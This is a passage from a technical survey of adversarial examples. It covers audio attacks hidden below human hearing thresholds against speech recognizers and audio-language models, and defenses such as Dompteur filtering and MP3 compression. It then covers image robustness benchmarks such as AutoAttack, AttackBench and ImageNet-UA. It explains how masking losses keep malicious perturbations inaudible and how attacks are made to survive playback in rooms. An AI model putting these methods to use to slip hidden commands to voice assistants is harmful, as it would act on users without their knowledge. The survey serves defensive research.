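The recognition loss falls as the model's output approaches the attacker's sentence. The masking loss is the average number of decibels by which the perturbation exceeds the masking threshold, counting frequencies where it is below the threshold as zero. The weight α sets how much audibility matters relative to the attack's success.

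Suppose a perturbation has levels of 20, 35, 41 and 10 dB at four frequencies, where the thresholds are 30, 30, 40 and 15 dB. The excesses are 0, 5, 1 and 0 dB, so the masking loss, which is their mean, is 1.5. Making the 20 dB component quieter would reduce the L2 norm but not the masking loss, because that component should already be inaudible. Qin and colleagues set no limit on the L-infinity norm while minimizing the masking loss, so the perturbation could be loud wherever the speech masked it.

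In both attacks, the threshold is a target that the perturbations can exceed. Even with λ at 0, Schönherr and colleagues' perturbations for speech exceeded it by about 3 dB on average. One cause is that a change at one frequency also affects neighboring frequencies.

### Noise energy and audible noise

Schönherr and colleagues attacked Kaldi, a speech recognition toolkit that many researchers use. For each setting, they paired recordings and target sentences at random 100 times. The highest success rate was 98%, for speech with λ at 40, the loosest of the three settings in this test. The lowest was 91%, for music with λ at 0. Strict thresholds therefore reduced the attack's final success rate only slightly, but they required more computation. When the researchers stopped after 500 steps, the output for speech at λ = 0 was still far from the target sentence on average.

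They measured the noise using the signal-to-noise ratio, where a high value means little noise, and the average excess over the hearing threshold, where a low value means little audible noise.

| Permitted excess (λ) | Signal-to-noise ratio | Average excess over the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| No hearing thresholds | 15.9 dB | 10.1 dB |
| 40 dB | 17.9 dB | 6.5 dB |
| 20 dB | 21.8 dB | 5.5 dB |
| 0 dB | 19.4 dB | 3.1 dB |

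The best setting is 20 dB by signal-to-noise ratio but 0 dB by excess over the threshold. The strict 0 dB setting needs more steps, each of which can add noise, but more of that noise stays where people should not hear it. The signal-to-noise ratio still counts this hidden noise in full. The comparison is only approximate because the ratio column covers only successful attacks, while the excess column covers all the speech clips in a test set.

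### Understanding the words and rating the sound

The same researchers ran two listening tests in a soundproof room with headphones. In one, 22 people typed what they heard in 21 clips, which they could replay as often as they liked. Nine clips were unaltered, nine contained an attack, and three contained only the added noise.

The word error rate is the number of wrong, missing and extra words divided by the number of words in the correct text. It was 12.59% for the original clips and 12.61% for the altered ones, so the attack did not make the speech harder to understand. The rate is high even for clean speech because the sentences came from the *Wall Street Journal* and none of the listeners were native speakers. Nobody recognized any speech in the added noise alone. What people typed for the altered clips matched the hidden sentences only in a few short, common words such as "is" and "the".

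An attack that everyone could hear might do equally well on this test, as long as people could still understand the words. The test is the audio equivalent of asking someone to name the object in an altered photograph.

In the other test, thirty people rated the sound quality of several versions of nine clips of speech, music and birdsong on a scale from 0 to 100, with the original available for comparison. The versions included an unmarked copy of the original and an attack made without hearing thresholds. The researchers discarded three people's answers under the standard rules for such tests.

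Listeners gave the attack without thresholds the lowest ratings for every clip, and on average it scored significantly lower than the attacks with thresholds. The original nearly always received 100 points, and the attacks usually received fewer. Listeners often rated the attacks about as highly as the original, with more than 80 points, for only one clip, a recording of birdsong. The thresholds reduced the audible damage but did not remove it. Schönherr and colleagues point out that in a real attack, listeners would not normally have the original for comparison.

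The average rating was slightly higher for λ = 0 than for 20 or 40, but only the difference between 0 and 40 was statistically significant. These ratings fit the ranking by excess over the threshold better than the ranking by signal-to-noise ratio.

### Three questions about the same attack

Qin and colleagues attacked Lingvo, a more modern recognizer, and succeeded on all 1,000 clips. They recruited 80 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk and excluded three who failed questions with obvious answers. Each person took one of three 20-task tests and could replay the clips. Qin and colleagues also compared their attack with Carlini and Wagner's.

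| Question and answer | Reference rate | Attack with masking threshold | Attack with norm limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is there any noise in this clip? "Yes" | 19% for clean clips | 23% | 66% |
| Which of these two clips sounds more natural? The original | 50% by guessing | 66% | 82% |
| Are these two clips identical? "Yes" | 85% for true duplicates | 76% | 24% |

Qin and colleagues consider the question about noise the most realistic because people heard one clip on its own. The difference between 23% and 19% was not statistically significant, but that does not prove that the clips sound the same, and the other tests suggest that they sound different.

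If listeners either could tell which clip was the original or guessed, a score of 66% means they could tell in about 32% of trials and guessed correctly in half of the rest. The question about identical clips gives a lower estimate. People called true duplicates identical 85% of the time, so if they called altered pairs identical 76% of the time, they heard the change in about 11% of trials. Someone with a faint impression of a difference may call two clips identical but still choose correctly when forced to pick one.

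The test conditions made detection easier than it would be in everyday life. The researchers asked people to wear headphones, and people improved with practice, by about 3% between the first and second half of a test. "Imperceptible" is a reasonable description of these attacks only when the listener can't compare the clip with the original.

### More noise that sounds cleaner

Ettenhofer, Schulze and Pizzi (2023), in *An Integrated Algorithm for Robust and Imperceptible Audio Adversarial Examples*, compared two versions of their attack on the same recognizer and the same 50 clips. One penalized the L2 norm of the perturbation, and the other penalized the amount by which it exceeded a hearing model's masking threshold.

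The average signal-to-noise ratio was 22.7 dB with the norm and 7.1 dB with the masking threshold. Relative to the speech, the noise in the masked version had about 37 times as much energy. Yet when 25 listeners judged single clips, they called the masked version clean 36% of the time and the norm version only 14% of the time. They judged the masked version identical to the original in 44% of comparisons and the norm version in none. An L2 limit set between the two would have allowed the attack that people found noisier and forbidden the one they found cleaner. (The paper's abstract describes the signal-to-noise ratio of the masked attacks as improved, but its table of results contains the lower values given here.)

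The test was small. Each listener judged two clips per version, so 36% is 18 answers out of 50. People called unaltered clips clean 82% of the time, which means the masked attack was still fairly noticeable. When they heard the original and an altered clip together and had to pick the original, they were right 80% of the time for both versions, so the hearing model gave no advantage in that task.

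### Attacks that have to survive a room

In all these experiments, the attacker fed the sound file directly into the recognizer. An attacker who plays the sound through a loudspeaker also has to deal with echoes, which depend on the room and on where the loudspeaker and microphone are. Qin and colleagues simulated this, and their masked attack never succeeded.

They therefore built versions that had to work in many randomly generated rooms, and tested them on 100 clips in 100 new simulated rooms. These versions succeeded about 63% of the time without masking and 49.65% of the time with it. Listeners heard noise in 83% of the masked clips, 100% of those made without masking, and 6% of the clean ones. The rate for clean clips was lower than the earlier 19%, probably because the other clips in this test were so obviously noisy. When people heard a masked clip together with its original, they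 identified the original 89% of the time.

Masking still helped, since listeners found the masked versions less distorted than the unmasked ones in 91% of comparisons. But a perturbation has to be stronger to work despite echoes, and the speech can no longer mask all of it.

An attack that works in a simulated room may fail in a real one. Ettenhofer and colleagues played their attacks in a small office, with the loudspeaker 50 centimeters from the microphone. The versions built for simulated rooms never produced the complete target sentence. After they adjusted the simulation to the office's echo, a version without masking succeeded in 8.4% of attempts.

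*IMPERIO* (Schönherr, Eisenhofer and colleagues, 2020) describes attacks on Kaldi that worked in different real rooms without advance knowledge of the rooms, even when there was no direct line between loudspeaker and microphone. The method can use hearing thresholds to reduce audible noise.

In *Black-box Adversarial Attacks on Commercial Speech Platforms with Minimal Information*, Zheng, Jiang and colleagues (2021) played attacks to commercial voice assistants and succeeded 52% of the time. The average signal-to-noise ratio was 9.65 dB, so the perturbation had about 11% as much energy as the original sound. After hearing the clips once, volunteers recognized the hidden command in only 6.4% of them. Like the transcription test, this measures whether people understand the command, and the volunteers may well have heard that something was wrong with the sound.

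### Dompteur: removing what people cannot hear

Masked attacks are possible because a recognizer processes sound that people cannot hear. In *DOMPTEUR*, Eisenhofer, Schönherr and colleagues (2021) delete this sound before recognition. They accept that some attacks will still succeed, but they want those attacks to be audible.

It splits a recording into short time steps and frequencies and compares the strength S of each component with the hearing threshold H at that point:

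keep the component if S > H + Φ, otherwise set it to zero

The margin Φ (phi) controls how much the filter removes. If the threshold is 40 dB and Φ is 0, the filter deletes a 38 dB component and keeps a 45 dB one. If Φ is 12, it deletes everything up to 52 dB, including sounds that people can hear. Another filter removes frequencies below 200 Hz and above 7,000 Hz, which contribute little to speech. The researchers then trained Kaldi from scratch on filtered recordings.

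Ordinary Kaldi had a word error rate of 5.90% on normal speech and 8.74% after the filter had removed only inaudible sound. Eisenhofer and colleagues conclude that ordinary recognizers rely partly on sound that people cannot hear, although some of the increase in errors may have come from the unfamiliar input. The retrained version did about equally well on both, with 6.33% on normal speech and 6.10% on filtered speech.

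Eisenhofer and colleagues tested the defense with an adaptive attack, in which the attacker has full knowledge of the filter. The attacker could change the recording by any amount. They argue that limiting the size of the changes would be unrealistic because a real attacker can always replace the whole recording with a spoken command. They ran the attack on 50 speech clips with four step sizes and kept the least noisy successful attack for each clip.

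| System under attack | Successes out of 50 | Average signal-to-noise ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Kaldi, attack without hearing thresholds | 50 | 5.8 dB |
| Ordinary Kaldi, attack with hearing thresholds | 37 | 8.7 dB |
| Dompteur, Φ = 0 | 50 | 3.4 dB |
| Dompteur, Φ = 6 | 46 | −4.7 dB |
| Dompteur, Φ = 9 | 27 | −7.1 dB |
| Dompteur, Φ = 12 | 2 | −15.6 dB |
| Dompteur, Φ = 14 | 0 | none succeeded |

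A negative ratio means the noise has more energy than the speech. The study's main result is that Dompteur forces an attacker to add 24.33 dB more noise on average. This figure compares the attack with hearing thresholds on ordinary Kaldi with the attack on Dompteur at Φ = 12, where only two attempts succeeded. At Φ = 0, where the filter removes only what people cannot hear, all 50 attacks succeeded with about 5 dB more noise. Most of Dompteur's protection therefore comes from also deleting some audible sound.

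One likely reason is that an attacker can make inaudible changes to audible sounds. In the earlier example of a 1 kHz tone at 60 dB, the masking threshold started at about 51.6 dB. Making that tone 0.3 dB louder amounts to adding a tone of about 31 dB at the same frequency, far below the threshold. At Φ = 0, the filter keeps the louder tone, including the change, because the tone as a whole is well above the threshold.

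The results also depend on the recording. With music, the adaptive attack on Dompteur at Φ = 0 had a signal-to-noise ratio of 26.4 dB, compared with 23.3 dB for the attack without hearing thresholds on ordinary Kaldi. The light filter did not force this attacker to add more noise. At Φ = 12, the ratio for music fell to 1.9 dB and only three of 50 attacks succeeded.

In a listening test, 355 people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk rated the sound quality of six clips, each in six versions: the original, a deliberately noisier one, an attack on ordinary Kaldi, and attacks on Dompteur at Φ = 0, 6 and 12. Differences between versions explained about 77% of the variation in ratings. Eisenhofer and colleagues conclude that Dompteur makes attacks clearly noticeable.

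This is hard to doubt for strong filtering, especially since the researchers picked the clips whose attacks at Φ = 12 were the least noisy. The 77% is weaker evidence about light filtering because it also reflects the contrast between the original and the deliberately noisy version, and the researchers had excluded everyone who could not tell those two apart.

Strong filtering also makes the recognizer less accurate. At Φ = 14, its word error rate on ordinary speech was 7.83%, about a third higher than ordinary Kaldi's. Eisenhofer and colleagues recommend a Φ of at least 12 against an attacker with full knowledge, but suggest that a lower Φ may be enough when the attacker has to play the sound in a room. Making attacks audible protects a user only if someone hears the noise and reacts to it.

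### MP3 compression as a defense

Compressing a recording as an MP3 also discards inaudible sound, and it doesn't require a new recognizer. *ADAGIO* (Das, Shanbhogue and colleagues, 2018) tested this on 500 attacks against DeepSpeech. Before compression, 92.45% of the attacks produced exactly the attacker's sentence, and none did afterward. But compression did not fully restore the correct text. The word error rate was 78% for the compressed attacks, compared with 40% for compressed clean speech.

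These attacks did not account for the compression. Das and colleagues did not test an adaptive attack, which they described as prohibitively slow and often unable to find a solution. But Carlini and Wagner had already made attacks that survive MP3 compression, with about 15 dB more distortion. Their average was −31 dB, so the increase brings it to about −16 dB, or changes of up to 16% of the largest value in the recording. MP3 compression therefore seems to make attacks louder without stopping them when the attacker expects it, much like Dompteur at Φ = 0.

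Compression can also make recognition worse. *MP3 Compression To Diminish Adversarial Noise in End-to-End Speech Recognition* (Andronic, Kürzinger and colleagues, 2020) measured errors in characters instead of words. The recognizer got 17.8% of characters wrong on clean speech, 62.2% on attacked speech and 57.4% on the same attacked speech after strong MP3 compression. When the speech contained white noise instead of an attack, at a signal-to-noise ratio of 10 dB, compression raised the error rate from 32.7% to 51.2%.

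Andronic and colleagues take this as evidence that MP3 compression reduces adversarial noise in particular. But the reduction was small, and the attacks did not adapt to the compression. Most of the perturbations also had more energy than the speech, so the experiment does not show how well compression removes noise hidden under a masking threshold.

Schönherr and colleagues applied MP3 compression to their own attacks, which garbled the hidden sentence but did not restore the original. They expected that training a recognizer on MP3 files would only move its weakness into the audible part of the sound. Eisenhofer and colleagues, whose team included Schönherr, later designed Dompteur to produce that outcome. It improves on plain compression because the recognizer is trained to work without the removed sound, and an operator can raise Φ to remove more.

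### Audibility scores for audio-language models

Recent work has turned to audio-language models, which process sound together with text and can answer questions about a recording or hold a spoken conversation. In *Hijacking Large Audio-Language Models via Context-Agnostic and Imperceptible Auditory Prompt Injection*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared nine earlier attacks on such models, including several from 2025, and rated eight as perceptible and one as partly imperceptible. In most of these attacks, the attacker is also the user and has little reason to hide the attack.

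Chen and colleagues studied a different situation, in which a third party alters a recording and the user may listen to it. They measured the change with the signal-to-noise ratio and three other computed scores. Mel-cepstral distance compares the spectra of two recordings on a frequency scale modeled on hearing. PESQ (Perceptual Evaluation of Speech Quality) predicts how people would rate speech quality, with a maximum of about 4.5. STOI (Short-Time Objective Intelligibility) predicts how well people would understand the words, with a maximum of 1.

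| Attack on speech recordings | Signal-to-noise ratio | Mel-cepstral distance | PESQ | STOI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With an L-infinity limit | 9.9 dB | 8.36 | 1.18 | 0.77 |
| With an L2 penalty | 22.2 dB | 5.56 | 2.23 | 0.90 |
| Chen and colleagues' own | 29.3 dB | 4.16 | 3.16 | 0.92 |

All four scores rank the attacks in the same order, but the gaps between attacks vary greatly from score to score. The attack with an L2 penalty and Chen and colleagues' own attack have almost the same predicted intelligibility, but their predicted quality differs by nearly a point. Schönherr's listeners likewise understood altered speech as well as the original but often rated its quality lower. A high STOI score is therefore poor evidence that people would not notice a change.

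The choice of reference recording also affects the scores. Chen and colleagues' own attack adds a slight echo, and they compared its output with a version of the original that also had an echo. The scores therefore reflect the attack's other effects but not how noticeable the echo itself is. Even against that reference, a PESQ of 3.16 is well below the top of the scale, so it is better evidence of fairly good quality than of imperceptibility.

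Chen and colleagues left attacks based on masking thresholds out of this comparison because earlier work had shown that simple filtering removes such perturbations. Eisenhofer and colleagues likewise found that the original masked attack never succeeded against Dompteur, but their adaptive attack succeeded on every clip at Φ = 0.

Engineers developed PESQ to assess telephone connections, and its predictions may be less reliable for perturbations produced by an optimizer. Ettenhofer's listeners preferred the attack with the much lower signal-to-noise ratio, so that ratio cannot reliably predict listeners' judgments either. Asking listeners the three questions that Qin and colleagues put to 80 people online in 2019 would be a more direct and fairly cheap test.

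## How image defenses perform against attacks outside their distance limit

A defense's robust accuracy can be misleadingly high because the attack in the test was too weak or because the norm limit excludes changes that fool the model. A stronger attack under the same limit can correct only the first problem.

### AutoAttack and the RobustBench rules

Researchers usually use AutoAttack, which Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein introduced in 2020, to avoid testing defenses with attacks that are too weak. It combines four attacks: two versions of projected gradient descent that adjust their own step size, one that searches for the smallest perturbation that causes an error, and one that uses only the model's outputs, not its gradients. An image counts as correctly classified only if all four attacks fail on it.

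Croce and colleagues demonstrate the benefit on 50 CIFAR-10 images with a limit of 8/255. Their example network labeled 46 of the unaltered images correctly. It labeled 29 (58%) correctly under an ordinary projected gradient attack, 27 under one of AutoAttack's attacks, and 26 (52%) when a second was added.

AutoAttack is also the standard test on the RobustBench leaderboard. It does not adapt to each defense, so Croce and colleagues restrict which defenses they accept. A network must generally have nonzero gradients, its output must not vary at random, and it must not run an optimization procedure while classifying. Defenses that break these rules often leave errors in place but make them harder for a gradient attack to find. The leaderboard also includes results from adaptive attacks and shows the lowest robust accuracy measured for each network.

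Adaptive attacks have exposed several false improvements on RobustBench, where researchers had added a component to a network that was already robust:

| Added component | Original network | With component, AutoAttack | With component, strongest known attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural ODE block, CIFAR-10 | 66.56% | 71.28% | 64.20% |
| MeanSparse, CIFAR-10 | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| MeanSparse, CIFAR-100 | 42.66% | 44.78% | 42.25% |

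Each component seemed to help under AutoAttack, but all three networks did slightly worse than the originals under the stronger attacks. The attack on the Neural ODE network reused perturbations made for the original network. MeanSparse removes small variations from a network's activations, which interferes with gradients, so the stronger attack on it used a smooth approximation of that step.

AutoAttack seems hard to improve on for ordinary adversarially trained networks. A newer attack, MALT, lowered the robust accuracy of the leading RobustBench network for CIFAR-100 only from 42.67% to 42.66%.

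### AttackBench: testing the attacks

Researchers who write their own tests may still use a weak attack without knowing it. In *AttackBench*, Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024) compared 102 implementations of 20 attacks on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks, allowing each implementation the same maximum number of passes through the network. For each image, they recorded the smallest perturbation with which each attack succeeded, and treated the smallest from any attack as the best known solution.

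They then plotted how a network's accuracy falls as the norm limit grows. A good attack makes the curve fall quickly, so the area under it is small. The optimality score compares an attack's curve with the curve for the best known solutions:

optimality = (a × ε₀ − area under the attack's curve) / (a × ε₀ − area under the best curve)

Here a is the network's accuracy on unaltered images, and ε₀ is the smallest limit at which the best known perturbations fool the network on every image. Suppose a network labels four images correctly and the smallest known perturbations that fool it have norms of 2, 4, 6 and 8. Then a is 1, ε₀ is 8, and the area under the best curve is 5, the average of the four norms. An attack that needs norms of 3, 5, 7 and 8 has an area of 5.75, so its optimality is (8 − 5.75)/(8 − 5), or 0.75.

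Different implementations of the same attack can score very differently. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) reports results for APGD, the self-adjusting gradient attack in AutoAttack. On CIFAR-10, the version in the AdvLib software library had an optimality of 90.9%, while the version in another library, ART, had 26%. Such gaps often come from details like the number of restarts or the choice of loss function. The researchers also found five programming errors in the code of some attacks.

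The error in robust accuracy that corresponds to an optimality of 26% depends on the network and the limit. The score compares attacks only with each other, so even the best known perturbation may be larger than necessary. Still, someone who chose the weaker library could easily overestimate a defense. *Adversarial Frontiers* (2026) continues this work with ensembles of attacks that search for the smallest perturbation.

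### The best scores within the usual limits

In April and May 2026, these networks led the RobustBench tables:

| Dataset and limit | Accuracy on unaltered images | Robust accuracy | Network published |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L-infinity 8/255 | 93.68% | 73.71% | 2024 |
| CIFAR-10, L2 0.5 | 95.54% | 84.97% | 2023 |
| ImageNet, L-infinity 4/255 | 78.62% | 59.68% | 2023 |

Undefended networks score 0% at all three limits. The 2017 network from Mądry and colleagues scores 44.04% on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, and the best result at that limit has since risen by almost 30 percentage points. The leading network in 2024 used 300 million additional synthetic images in training.

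These scores have survived strong tests, and weak attacks probably explain little of the progress. They describe only small changes in one norm, however.

### Attacks with an LPIPS limit

Laidlaw and colleagues searched a wider set of changes by limiting LPIPS distance instead of a norm. They used a version of LPIPS without the weights fitted to people's judgments. The attacker may change the image in any way that keeps this distance at or below ε.

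An attack can easily find the best small step within an L2 or L-infinity limit. This is harder with LPIPS, which is defined by a neural network, because the best step depends on how each pixel affects the network's activations. The projected gradient search estimates these effects before each step, then looks for the step that raises the loss most for a given movement of the activations.

Suppose an image has two pixels, and changing either by one unit raises the loss equally. If changing the first pixel moves the activations four times as far as changing the second, the best step under an LPIPS limit changes the second pixel 16 times as much as the first. The best step under an L2 limit would change both equally. If a step takes the image past the LPIPS limit, the attack moves it approximately back to the limit.

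Their other attack, the Lagrangian search, lets the image pass the limit at first but penalizes it for doing so. It maximizes

margin − λ × max(0, d − ε)

The margin is the network's score for the most likely wrong label minus its score for the right one, and d is the LPIPS distance from the original image. With a distance limit of ε = 0.5 and a penalty weight of λ = 10, an image with a margin of 3 at d = 0.7 has a penalized margin of 3 − 10 × 0.2 = 1. An image with a margin of 2 at d = 0.5 has no penalty and keeps its margin of 2, so the attack ranks it higher. With λ = 1, the first image would rank higher, at 2.8, despite being outside the limit, so the attack adjusts λ as it searches.

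### Perceptual adversarial training

Laidlaw and colleagues then trained classifiers on images from a faster version of the Lagrangian search. They call this perceptual adversarial training. The faster version doesn't search for the best λ or move images back within the limit at the end. Some training images may therefore exceed the limit, but training takes only slightly longer than ordinary adversarial training.

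They tested the method on ImageNet-100, a subset of ImageNet with 100 categories, using a common network design called ResNet-50. The test included five types of attack that perceptual training had not used, at the medium strengths from their viewing study. The spatial attack is the one that shifts pixels slightly. The "all five" column gives the share of images that a network classifies correctly under every one of the five attacks:

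| Training | Unaltered | L-infinity | L2 | JPEG | Spatial | Recoloring | All five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 89.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 2.4% | 0.0% |
| L-infinity attacks | 81.7% | 55.7% | 3.7% | 10.8% | 4.6% | 37.5% | 0.5% |
| L2 attacks | 75.3% | 46.1% | 41.0% | 56.6% | 22.8% | 31.2% | 12.3% |
| Perceptual | 72.6% | 45.0% | 37.7% | 53.0% | 51.3% | 45.1% | 32.5% |

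The network trained on L-infinity attacks has the highest accuracy, 55.7%, when the test uses only those attacks. Its accuracy drops to 0.5% when the attacker can choose among all five types. Perceptual training lowers accuracy against L-infinity attacks by about 11 percentage points, but the resulting network withstands all five types on 32.5% of images. It also lowers accuracy on unaltered images from 89.1% to 72.6%.

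The CIFAR-10 results show a similar reversal. Against L-infinity attacks at the usual limit of 8/255, L-infinity training had a robust accuracy of 49.0% and perceptual training 30.2%, so a leaderboard based on that norm would rank L-infinity training higher. Against the combination of L-infinity, L2, spatial and recoloring attacks, its robust accuracy was 1.0%, compared with 21.9% for perceptual training.

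### Why perceptual training still fails on most images

Even after perceptual training, the ImageNet-100 network mislabels 67.5% of images when the attacker can choose among the five attack types. It mislabels 27.4% without any attack, so the attacks account for the other 40.1 percentage points. The Lagrangian search with an LPIPS limit is stronger and reduces the network's accuracy to 2.4%, which is still the highest of any classifier tested against it on ImageNet-100.

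One likely reason is that the attack used in training is weaker than the attack used in the test. Training needs new adversarial images at every step, so a thorough search would take too much computation. The perceptually trained network still classified 29.2% of images correctly under the projected gradient search with the same LPIPS limit, so the result depends heavily on the search method.

The LPIPS limit also allows a very wide range of changes. In Laidlaw and colleagues' comparison, the Lagrangian search succeeded on nearly all the images that were vulnerable to L2 or spatial attacks, and on many others. A network must give the same answer across all these changes while still distinguishing 100 categories. Its lower accuracy on unaltered images suggests that it already has trouble doing both.

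A mismatch between the training and test distances explains less. The network in the table was trained with LPIPS computed from its own activations, but tested with LPIPS computed from AlexNet's. Training with AlexNet's distance raised accuracy under the Lagrangian search from 2.1% to 9.8% on CIFAR-10, but lowered it from 2.4% to 1.6% on ImageNet-100.

Viewers noticed 27% of the Lagrangian attacks at the medium limit, so some of the failures involve visible changes, but too few to explain why the network failed on 97.6% of images. Perceptual training clearly improves on norm training in these tests, but it does not make a classifier robust to changes that people overlook.

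### Training against several attack types

A more direct approach is to train on every type of attack the defender can think of. Laidlaw and colleagues compared three ways to do this on CIFAR-10: training on one randomly chosen attack at each step, on the average loss over all the attacks, or on whichever attack causes the highest loss.

| Training | Unaltered | L-infinity | L2 | Spatial | Recoloring | All four |
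|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L-infinity only | 86.8% | 49.0% | 19.2% | 4.8% | 54.5% | 1.0% |
| Random attack | 85.2% | 22.0% | 23.4% | 1.2% | 46.9% | 0.7% |
| Average loss | 86.8% | 39.9% | 39.6% | 20.3% | 64.8% | 14.7% |
| Highest loss | 84.0% | 25.7% | 30.5% | 40.0% | 63.8% | 21.4% |
| Perceptual, own activations | 82.4% | 30.2% | 34.9% | 46.4% | 71.0% | 21.9% |
| Perceptual, AlexNet | 71.6% | 28.7% | 33.3% | 64.5% | 67.5% | 27.8% |

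Training on the highest loss gave much better protection against the combination than L-infinity training, but it nearly halved accuracy against L-infinity attacks. It also runs every attack at every step, so training with four attack types takes about four times as long as with one. Perceptual training did at least as well in about a quarter of the time. On the larger ImageNet-100 images, the researchers had enough compute for only the random method, which classified 0.9% of images correctly under all five attacks.

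Training on several attacks did not protect networks against a new one either. Two networks, one trained on the average loss across the attacks and the other on the highest, each classified only 1.1% of CIFAR-10 images correctly under the Lagrangian search with an LPIPS limit.

A defender who cares only about norms can use a method that takes less computation. *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training* (2025) describes earlier work in which researchers took a network that resisted attacks under one norm and fine-tuned it on L1 and L-infinity attacks. This also protected it against the norms in between, such as L2. The 2025 paper studies how to update a defense as new types of attack appear. With this approach, defenders don't have to anticipate every type, but the network is exposed to new ones until it is updated.

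### The first ImageNet-UA benchmark

Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, built ImageNet-UA, a benchmark of attacks that defenders are not supposed to train on. Its six attacks are L1 perturbations, elastic warping, changes to JPEG coefficients, fog, snow and Gabor noise, which covers the image with small striped patterns.

The attacks optimize their distortions to make the network err. The snow attack, for instance, adjusts the brightness and direction of its snowflakes. The optimized snowflakes were fainter than random ones but caused errors more often.

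Comparing attacks fairly requires a common scale, because a fog strength of 8 has no obvious equivalent in pixel changes. Kang and colleagues trained networks against each attack and measured how well they resisted that same attack. The weakest useful strength was one that a trained network could handle almost as well as unaltered images. The strongest either reduced the network's accuracy below 25% or produced images that confused people. Between these, they chose six strengths for each attack that were about as hard for the trained networks as six L-infinity limits from 1/255 to 32/255.

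A defense's score for one attack is

100 × (sum of its accuracies at the six strengths) / (sum of the reference accuracies)

The reference accuracies come from the best networks trained on that attack. If a defense's accuracies on one attack are 80, 70, 50, 30, 10 and 0%, they add up to 240. If the reference accuracies add up to 400, the defense's score on that attack is 100 × 240/400 = 60. The overall score is the average of its scores on the six attacks.

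Kang and colleagues trained 48 networks on ImageNet-100 with different attacks and strengths. Some of the results for norm training were:

| Training limit | Accuracy on unaltered images | Score against L-infinity attacks | Score against the six unforeseen attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.7% | 7.3 | 14.0 |
| L-infinity 4/255 | 83.9% | 72.1 | 42.3 |
| L-infinity 8/255 | 79.8% | 82.6 | 42.2 |
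| L-infinity 16/255 | 74.5% | 89.1 | 37.5 |
| L-infinity 32/255 | 70.8% | 88.1 | 31.8 |
| L2 9.4 | 76.8% | 79.6 | 50.7 |

L-infinity training with a limit of up to 4/255 improved scores against both L-infinity and unforeseen attacks. Between 4/255 and 16/255, the score against L-infinity attacks rose by 17 points, while the score against unforeseen attacks fell by almost 5. Testing only on L-infinity attacks would have missed this decline.

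Combining L-infinity and L2 training took twice the computation but raised the best score against unforeseen attacks only from 50.7 to 50.9. AugMix mixes random changes into the training images and uses no adversarial examples. It raised a different ResNet-50's score from 13.2 to 23.2 and slightly improved its accuracy on unaltered images.

### The larger benchmark of 2023

In 2023, Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues released a new version of "Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries" with 19 attacks, eight of which form the main test. Four of the eight came from the earlier version: JPEG, elastic, snow and Gabor. The other four overlay wood-like rings on the image, add colored glitches, cover it with colored polygons ("kaleidoscope") or make parts of it look coarsely pixelated.

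Each attack still has a norm limit, but it applies to the distortion's settings, not to the pixels. In the wood attack, for example, it restricts how far the attacker can adjust the ring pattern. Projected gradient descent then finds the most damaging settings. Each attack has three strengths, and the main score is the average accuracy over the eight attacks at medium strength.

The distortions are often easy to see, so Kaufmann and colleagues checked whether people could still identify the object. Four people labeled each image, and the researchers took the majority answer. People were right on 95.4% of unaltered images and 91.2% of attacked ones. The glitch attack was an exception, with 80.2% correct and 16.0% judged corrupted or ambiguous. For the other seven attacks, the correct label survives in at least 90% of cases, which leaves a lot of room for improvement in these scores on the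 full ImageNet dataset:

| Network | Unaltered | L-infinity 4/255 | Eight unforeseen attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, undefended | 76.1% | 0.0% | 1.6% |
| ResNet-50, trained with L-infinity 8/255 | 54.5% | 38.9% | 10.0% |
| ResNet-50, trained with L2 limit of 5 | 56.1% | 34.1% | 13.9% |
| ConvNeXt-base, trained with L-infinity 4/255 | 76.1% | 58.0% | 22.3% |
| ViT-base, trained with L-infinity 4/255 | 76.8% | 57.1% | 25.8% |
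| ConvNeXt-V2-large, undefended | 87.3% | 0.0% | 19.2% |
| DINOv2 ViT-large, undefended | 86.1% | 15.3% | 27.7% |

Among adversarially trained networks, those with higher norm robustness tended to do better against unforeseen attacks. Across all networks, however, norm robustness is a poor predictor of performance against these attacks. ConvNeXt-V2-large has no norm robustness at 4/255 but does almost twice as well against the unforeseen attacks as the ResNet-50 trained against L-infinity attacks.

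The average also hides large differences between attacks. The ConvNeXt network with L-infinity training classified 39.0% of images correctly under the JPEG attack but only 2.5% under the kaleidoscope attack. DINOv2, a network pretrained on a very large set of images without labels, classified 14.3% correctly under the JPEG attack and 46.2% under the kaleidoscope attack.

DINOv2's lead may be partly an effect of weak attacks. Its accuracy under ordinary projected gradient descent fell only from 16.7% at an L-infinity limit of 2/255 to 14.4% at 8/255, which suggests that the attack was getting stuck. When Kaufmann and colleagues ran the gradient attacks from AutoAttack, DINOv2's accuracy fell to 0.0% at every limit. At 4/255, the same attacks reduced the accuracy of the ResNet-50 trained against L-infinity attacks only from 38.9% to 33.8%. The unforeseen attacks also use projected gradient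 descent, so stronger versions of them might lower DINOv2's score too.

Perceptual training had a much smaller advantage on this benchmark than in Laidlaw and colleagues' own tests. On ImageNet-100, it scored 26.2%, while the best L2 training scored 25.0% and L-infinity training scored 17.5%. In the earlier tests, its average accuracy against attacks absent from training was 46.4%, compared with 31.5% for L2 training. Part of that lead therefore probably depended on the choice of attacks. Adding a penalty for variation in the network's high-level features raised perceptual training's score on the benchmark to 29.5%.

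On CIFAR-10, L-infinity training scored 39.8% against unforeseen attacks, while a method that learns what noise to add during training to resist several norms at once scored 51.1%. Combining L-infinity training at 4/255 with PixMix, which blends other pictures into the training images, raised the score from 37.3% to 45.1%. Training on more than one kind of change can thus help against unforeseen attacks, though Kang and colleagues gained little from combining L-infinity and L2.

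### How much protection norm training gives elsewhere

Defenders of norm training can reply that partial protection is better than none, and the results support them to some extent. Training with an L2 limit helped two networks that had not trained on warping or snow. It raised a ResNet-50's accuracy against the eight unforeseen attacks from 1.6% to 13.9%, and on ImageNet-100 it raised a network's score on Kang and colleagues' measure from 14.0 to 50.7.

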